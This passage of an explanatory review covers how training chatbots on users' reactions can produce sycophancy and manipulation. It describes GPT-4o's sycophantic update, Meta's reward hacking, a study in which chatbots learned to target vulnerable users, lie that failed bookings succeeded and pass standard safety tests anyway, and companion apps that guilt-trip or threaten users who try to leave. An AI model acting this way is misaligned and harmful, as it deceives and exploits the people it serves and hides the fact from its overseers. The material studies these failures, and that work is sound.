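Philosophers and economists sometimes appeal instead to idealised preferences, what people would want if they were calm and well informed and had time to think. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that this moves the problem without solving it. Some people think their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so favouring calm reflection already assumes an answer about which preferences are true.

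Both papers recommend asking people what they think of their preferences and of how they came to have them. A person might welcome a new taste that came from exploring, but resent the same taste if a system had secretly cultivated it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users beforehand how its recommendations might change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This seems fairer than choosing a baseline for them, but it doesn't settle every conflict. Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak wish to have different tastes shouldn't automatically override a strong liking.

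Baselines can still be useful without being neutral, especially if several very different ones agree. In the simulation, unpenalised long-term training scored worst against both baselines. Kuaishou's experiment on return visits had much of what a test on real people would need: random assignment, a system trained on future sessions, and more than 100 days of use. Surveys of both groups before and after could have shown whether their tastes had diverged and whether people were glad of the change.

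## How chatbots are trained on users' reactions

A feed chooses among other people's posts, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' reactions changes what it writes, including its tone and how readily it agrees. The data are similar to a feed's. They include whether a user continues the conversation after a reply, and many apps also collect thumbs-up ratings, emoji reactions and requests for a different reply.

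### From a conversation to a new version of the chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts text, and the company then trains it on examples of good replies. Many companies then pay people to compare replies, and train the chatbot towards the replies those people prefer. Users' reactions, which cost almost nothing to collect, can supplement or replace these paid judgements.

The company logs conversations and turns each reaction into a label for the reply that came before it. For example, a reply might get a 1 if the user answered and a 0 if they left. A reward model, often a smaller language model, learns from these labels to score replies it has not seen before. If users chose between two replies, the usual method fits the scores so that

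chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the chatbot draft several replies and send the one with the highest score. Suppose a user writes late at night that they have argued with their sister and can't stop thinking about it. The figures here are invented:

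| Draft reply | Chance that the user answers | Usefulness, as the user sees it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests getting some sleep and ringing her tomorrow | 35% | 8 out of 10 |
| Asks what the argument was about | 70% | 6 out of 10 |
| Blames the sister and asks what else she has done | 85% | 2 out of 10 |
| Offers brief sympathy | 30% | 3 out of 10 |

If a user described an argument with their sister, a reward model trained on whether users answer would give the highest score to the reply that blames her. The most useful reply would score poorly because it gives the user a good reason to put the phone down. Being useful and getting an answer don't always conflict, since a question about the argument is fairly useful and likely to be answered.

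Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts can make an occasional habit common. If one draft in ten blames the sister, and such drafts always score highest, a user will see a draft that blames her 10% of the time when the chatbot writes only one, 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴) when it writes four, and 81% of the time when it writes sixteen.

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a reward model is unreliable on replies unlike those it learned from. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they can add the highest-scoring replies to the examples that the chatbot learns to imitate. Once the new version is released, users' reactions to it provide labels for the next round of training.

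### Chai's tests of conversation length and return visits

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used a reward model to keep people talking and coming back. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter language model called GPT-J, which Chai had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. The chatbot drafted four replies at a time, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The scores were used only to choose between replies, not to change the chatbot.

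Chai tried three kinds of label: whether the conversation continued, whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The ratings were of limited use, partly because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. Reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

The most informative test followed new users for 30 days. Chai randomly gave them the chatbot with no reward model or with one of three versions of the reward model. The table shows the change for each version compared with no reward model.

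| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase brings that to about 13.

The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it led about twice as many extra people to return. This may be because people are more likely to return to a chatbot when it disappoints them less, which would be an ordinary improvement in quality. Adding the continuation label may have increased retention slightly more, but the margins of error, about 4.5 percentage points each, are too wide to be sure.

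More data made the reward model more effective. In a separate test, a model trained on 12 million examples lengthened conversations by 51%, and each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points. The paper is unpolished and still has an "X" in place of some results, but the main tests used large randomised groups. These tests measured only behaviour in the app, so they can't show whether the extra conversation was good for users.

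### Meta's tests of hearts and engagement

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes more recent tests in which Meta researchers trained the Meta AI chatbot to win heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Users gave one to only about one reply in 1,000, but those who gave more on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have done both.

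The researchers trained a reward model to predict users' heart reactions and combined it with two others that scored helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

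The retrained chatbots were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users' hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, and in one conversation it did so at every turn. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to encourage.

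In this case, training on approval produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations, so training on users' reactions does not always lead a chatbot to prolong them. The behaviour a chatbot learns depends heavily on which reaction the company counts and when users tend to give it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system more explicitly designed to improve engagement. It runs the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers measured the "breadth" of engagement, the average share of days on which people engaged, and its "depth", the average amount of engagement among those who engaged at all. From the public launch in July 2024 to April 2025, Meta released eight versions and tested each for a week against the existing one. Seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

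The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Nie and colleagues also built models to predict whether a user would answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided the predictions were unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. They also tended to give one to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to ask fewer clarifying questions and write more. Meta used the models' predictions only to help select examples for the chatbot to imitate.

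Even with annotators, training went wrong in version 12. The reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well in ways that people did not like, including heavy use of emojis. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to limit this kind of optimisation, but a limit that protects engagement may not protect users.

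Some of Meta's gains probably came from making a better product. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The chatbot also refused harmless requests much less often.

Neither Meta system was trained directly on return visits, which Han and colleagues describe as hard to predict from individual replies. The AI characters were trained on one reply at a time, so they had no direct reward for changing users over weeks. However, Meta judged each version by a week of engagement. Krueger and colleagues' toy experiments showed that repeatedly keeping the most successful version can favour longer-term influence. Meta's tests can't show whether that happened.

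### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed product involved ChatGPT. Users' choices played a large part in training GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The Wall Street Journal published the article, and Low (2025) reproduces it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

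Early versions that relied heavily on this data were not much better at science or reasoning, but people loved them. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added another reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests.

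Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply has the higher total once *w* is above one third, even though it scores lower on the main reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. By then, the company was using the rate at which people came back each day or week as an important measure of success. Engineers made many candidate updates, picked a handful that did well on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version,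 known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. A member of the team told the reporters that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against good test scores and good results from users, and decided to release the update.

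OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained. ChatGPT told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential", and Fortune described a screenshot in which it encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

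OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account published on 2 May, it admitted that it should have paid more attention to the testers, but also said that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers had only felt the model was slightly off. This is hard to reconcile with the discussion in the Slack channel. The two could both be accurate if that discussion took place outside formal testing, but they give quite different impressions of how clear the warning was.

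The restored version had the problem too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was an update from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version partly because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can become noticeably more sycophantic in ordinary use after training on users' approval, and that such a chatbot can do well in A/B tests. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate results for each change. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so the average user may still have liked the update. The pressure towards engagement came mainly from choosing a version that brought people back, rather than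 from the new reward, which did not directly favour longer conversations.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training, so that the model was rewarded for avoiding sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on test conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI took these measurements itself, after training the model to avoid sycophancy, but the results from real traffic make it less likely that the model had only learned to do well on the test conversations.

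OpenAI kept training on users' preferences. GPT-5 included a router, software that decides which model should answer each message, and OpenAI continued to train it partly on which replies users preferred. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and did not measure success by time spent. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for a tool, but HH had also done well on that measure.

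Many users disliked the less agreeable GPT-5, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user wrote that the new model had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to the Journal article that Low reproduces. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

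### Simulated users who reward bad advice

GPT-4o flattered people fairly openly, and the public noticed within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* whether the same kind of training could produce behaviour that is more harmful and harder to spot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the rejected ones, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

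The researchers built four settings in which users would approve of things they shouldn't.

| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
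| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after the user tried it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except some about trying something harmful. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

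Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also trained the chatbot with mostly sensible simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else proper advice. It identified the vulnerable users from details in the conversation. In the main experiment, these details suggested that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such descriptions.

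Training on users' approval can teach a chatbot to target vulnerable users even if they are only 2% of the total. Suppose vulnerable users approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time, while other users approve of good advice 90% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time. A chatbot that always gives good advice gets approval in 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 30% = 88.8% of conversations. One that always gives harmful advice gets approval in only 11.6%, but one that gives harmful advice only to vulnerable users gets it in 90%. The gain is small, but targeting doesn't reduce approval among the other 98%, so nothing in the training discourages it.

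#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was poor at recognising this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political settings, it caught much of the harmful material,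 but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through.

The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. A test that doesn't include the kind of person a chatbot has learned to target will mostly measure how well it behaves towards everyone else.

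Williams and colleagues also asked one of the trained chatbots to write out its reasoning privately before it replied. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included plans to manipulate or deceive them for their supposed benefit. Under the criteria for manipulation discussed earlier, this might count as evidence of intent. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

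#### How far the simulation applies to real chatbots

The simulation shows what this kind of training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they admit that the feedback was unrealistic in the setting about trying something harmful. They argue that the result matters even if only a few real users give such feedback. That is a reasonable case that targeting is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely targeting is in a product also trained on accuracy, safety and expert judgements.

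Llama-3-8B was also a small model by the standards of 2024. The researchers saw the same kind of harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result was probably not a quirk of Llama. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, apparently because the training became unstable.

Williams and colleagues also cite similar evidence from real people. In a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. The stakes were much lower than in the therapy setting, and the models had no information about individual judges, so they could not tailor their answers to each one.

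OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes a chatbot that had become too agreeable with users in general. It does not show that the chatbot had learned to single out vulnerable people. Tests at Chai and Meta can't show whether chatbots do this either, because their results are averages across users or types of conversation. If a chatbot treated 2% of its users very differently, those averages would barely change.

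## What companion chatbots say to keep people talking

Chai and Meta measured how long people talked to their chatbots, but published much less about what the chatbots said to keep them talking. Outside researchers have tried to find out by auditing apps, interviewing users and running experiments. They describe chatbots that are always available, agree with the user, claim to have feelings and to need the user, and resist goodbyes. Each behaviour could act on a different part of the need to belong, but resisting goodbyes is the only one with good experimental evidence that it prolongs conversations.

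### Constant availability

A chatbot can meet the need for frequent contact more reliably than friends, who sleep, go to work and lose patience. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) compares AI companions with pets, celebrities, objects and other people. A companion chatbot appears to be available, as a pet usually is, and also able to tell people that their feelings make sense, as a friend can. De Freitas thinks this combination makes unusually strong attachment likely.

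Some chatbots remind users that they will always be there. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman told her chatbot on Replika, a companion app, that she worried she would die alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet plenty of people, and added "you have me". She said this reply made it seem less like a tool and more like a person. When she later wanted to go out and talk to people, it encouraged her, but said that until then she would always have it.

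That is hard to call manipulation, but another woman's companion came closer to setting her against her family. When her parents objected to her going to a concert, the chatbot said they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her.

The chatbots also kept asking questions. One man told his companion that talking had made him feel better, which could have ended the conversation. The chatbot asked whether the feeling was warmth or relief, and offered to sweet-talk him for a while.

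Asking a question can be polite, but repeated questions can feel like pressure. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called Day and hid its conversation strategies from the 22 adults who talked to it for a month. Some felt "pushed" when Day kept asking how things had made them feel. They felt it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject. The study examined who seemed to control the conversation, so it offers little evidence on whether the questions kept people talking.

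Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use. They link users' dependence to getting exactly what they want with very little effort. The chatbots in these accounts offer agreement, role-play and often sex as well as availability, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the appeal is due to availability alone.

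### Agreement

A chatbot that agrees with people appeals to their need for approval, and it can supply approval without limit. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of them were, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The forum may sometimes have been too harsh, but the models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, including faking a supervisor's signature.

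In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

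The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined disputes. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 50% of those who had received agreeing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

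Participants still rated the agreeable replies as higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy thinking of themselves as good, and that agreement lets them do so without changing anything. Participants also often mistook agreement for impartiality, calling the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair". However, the other chatbot disapproved of them, so some of their preference may just be a dislike of criticism.

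Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this problem by adding a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. They had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging version without knowing which was which. When asked which one they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

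People mainly look to one another to feel understood. In a separate study by the same team, people wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. The agreeable chatbot outscored the neutral one by the most on these same kinds of support.

The team then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, and it did not remember earlier conversations. At the end, people with the agreeable version felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. The gap was 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. People with the agreeable version were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with others.

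Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. But the drop in satisfaction is small, and the team had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. They also picked topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Participants had to complete a set number of conversations, so the study can't show whether agreement would have led them to talk more.

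Another experiment suggests that sycophancy may not keep people talking longer, at least within a single conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people respected an objective chatbot less than a strongly sycophantic one (average ratings of 3.66 and 4.47), but they exchanged about as many messages with each (averages of 3.57 and 3.28). An ordinary chatbot scored about as well as the sycophantic versions, so adding flattery did not improve the ratings. Agreement may matter more for whether people come back, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

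*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial trend towards more agreement or flattery over time.

### Claimed feelings

A chatbot that says it loves someone appeals to their need to feel cared for. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether it would recognise her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that it probably did love her. Such statements can also affect people who aren't fooled. A man who knew that his companion was virtual was still "deeply, deeply moved" when it said it wished it could cook for him.

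The most detailed evidence on chatbots claiming to have feelings comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The study collected the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label 391,562 messages. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point.

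Moore and colleagues allow that declarations of love may keep people talking, or that people already absorbed in a long conversation may be more likely to make and receive them. The chatbots were also partly following the user's lead. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages. Some claimed feelings may therefore be another form of agreement, with the chatbot returning the user's affection. The logs come from only 19 users, all chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

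### Claimed need for the user

Some chatbots also act as if they need looking after. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did or was only using it. Another mentioned to ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

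De Freitas explains the pull of such remarks with attachment theory, which was first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. In this theory, an attachment system leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, and a caregiving system leads them to offer it when someone else seems upset. A companion that consoles its user and claims to be lonely can activate both systems. Leaving then means giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to be in need.

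De Freitas suggests that this could also lead users to give the chatbot care they would otherwise have given to friends or family. Older people who have lost a partner or a pet might be especially likely to do this, because they have fewer others to look after. The usual worry is instead that a chatbot satisfies people's wish for company, so they look for less of it elsewhere.

Two predictions follow from this argument, and nobody has tested either yet. If researchers made people more attached to a chatbot, its pleas should become more effective at keeping them in the conversation. And if caring for a chatbot leads people to replace human company with it, users who feel responsible for the chatbot should do this more than other users, even when they are no more attached to it.

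Much as De Freitas would expect, one of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought her companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel "alive" only while they were talking. Caring for something can be satisfying, as pet owners know, but a chatbot doesn't need care the way a pet does.

### Resistance to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app, so the app can often detect when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations.

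The researchers audited six apps to see how they use this information. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
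| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish, which had none, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A polite host might say much the same, so the 37.4% of replies counted as manipulative includes some fairly mild remarks. Replies in which the companion described physically holding the user back, or implied that they needed its permission to go, made up about 5% of all replies from the five apps. The apps' replies were real, but the farewells were staged, even though the study's abstract refers to "real farewells". Someone who had used an app for months might get different replies.

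The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

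| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Readers' intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say "before you go" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

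All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest effect at 14 times the engagement, but that figure is so high partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost nothing. In absolute terms, the "before you go" hook gained about three messages and 80 seconds. That hook also practically requires a reply, since the obvious response is to ask what the chatbot was going to say. The participants had not decided for themselves to leave, so they may have been easier to keep talking than someone with a real need to go.

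The hook worked by making people curious, and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a repeat study with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 out of 100 among those who had talked for 15 minutes, while their expectation of enjoying more conversation stayed at about 57. This resembles the distinction between wanting something and liking it. The hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a bond with the chatbot. Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left.

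Some people also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after eight that evening.

The tactics can also hurt the company. Readers who saw the arm-grabbing reply or "I exist solely for you" were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. But the "before you go" hook, which kept people longest, did not significantly increase any of these reactions. If actual customers respond the same way, a company that watches for complaints will drop its crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. However, the readers were judging a made-up company from a single exchange,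 and actual customers may not do what the readers said they would.

These results give only limited support to De Freitas's account of caregiving. He reasonably cites the audit as direct evidence that apps appeal to caregiving. But the reply that most clearly presented the chatbot as needing the user kept people talking for the least time, and guilt did not explain why anyone stayed. Participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt may require a more established relationship.

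People in longer relationships describe stronger reactions. When the woman with the Replika companion decided to delete the app after an exam, the companion's farewell made her second-guess the decision. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to end a relationship with a possessive Character.AI companion, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She said the threat frightened her, although she knew the companion wasn't a real person, and discouraged her from trying another AI relationship.

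### Benchmarks of companionship behaviour

An audit of apps covers only a few products at one moment. Benchmarks give many models the same prompts, which makes them easier to compare. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours, and classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, all now old). A warm reply to a lonely person also counts as reinforcing companionship, so a high score isn't necessarily bad. Kaffee and colleagues argue that users need emotional support as well as boundaries.

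*CompanionBench* (2026), which tests models in Chinese and English, is designed to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Real support includes knowing when to challenge someone and when to accept uncertainty instead of rushing to a solution. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. If that holds for the apps people use, the most immersive companions may be among the least helpful.

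Few benchmarks test directly for attempts to keep people talking. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) includes 18 prompts on manipulative engagement and 18 on emotional over-attachment, but each tests only one exchange. The possessive companion on Character.AI seemed like a gentleman at first, so it would probably have passed a test of one exchange.

### Where the behaviour comes from

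An audit records what a chatbot says, but it does not show whether the chatbot pleads with users to stay because the company instructed it to, because it was trained to increase engagement, or because it is imitating fiction. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

There are sometimes clues to where these messages come from. Shen and colleagues report that people who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts in 2025 saw a message warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message was built into the app's interface, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved it. By contrast, a user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Fiction is the most likely source of that threat, although the company still chose to host the companion.

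In other cases, it is unclear whether the company designed the behaviour deliberately. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion that picked quarrels and then blocked her. She used up her free messages winning it back, and then had to pay for more. The company benefits from this, but the chatbot may be imitating romantic fiction, where jealous quarrels are common. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but interviews and chat excerpts are not enough to establish this.

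The audit gives reason to doubt that training for engagement always makes chatbots clingy. Chai had used a reward model to lengthen conversations in 2023, and had trained its chatbot on novels, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps. It may have changed its system before the audit. Meta's experiment with heart reactions also produced a chatbot that said goodbye too often. Flourish used none of these tactics, which shows that an app can avoid them. But Flourish may differ from the others in its instructions, model and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

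A company could use a fairly simple test to find out why its chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye. It could send the same few hundred goodbyes to its model before and after engagement training, and with and without the instructions that define each character. If the pleading appeared only after the training, the training would be the likely cause. If it appeared only with certain characters, the company would know which instructions to rewrite.

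## How repeated chatbot use affects attachment and loneliness

The worry that people who talk to a chatbot for weeks will grow attached to it and end up lonelier is more serious than the worry that one chat will run a minute longer before they get on with their day. Trials of up to a month have had seemingly conflicting results, partly because they compared chatbot use with different alternatives. For example, a chatbot may relieve loneliness more than watching YouTube but less than texting a classmate.

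### Relief straight after a conversation

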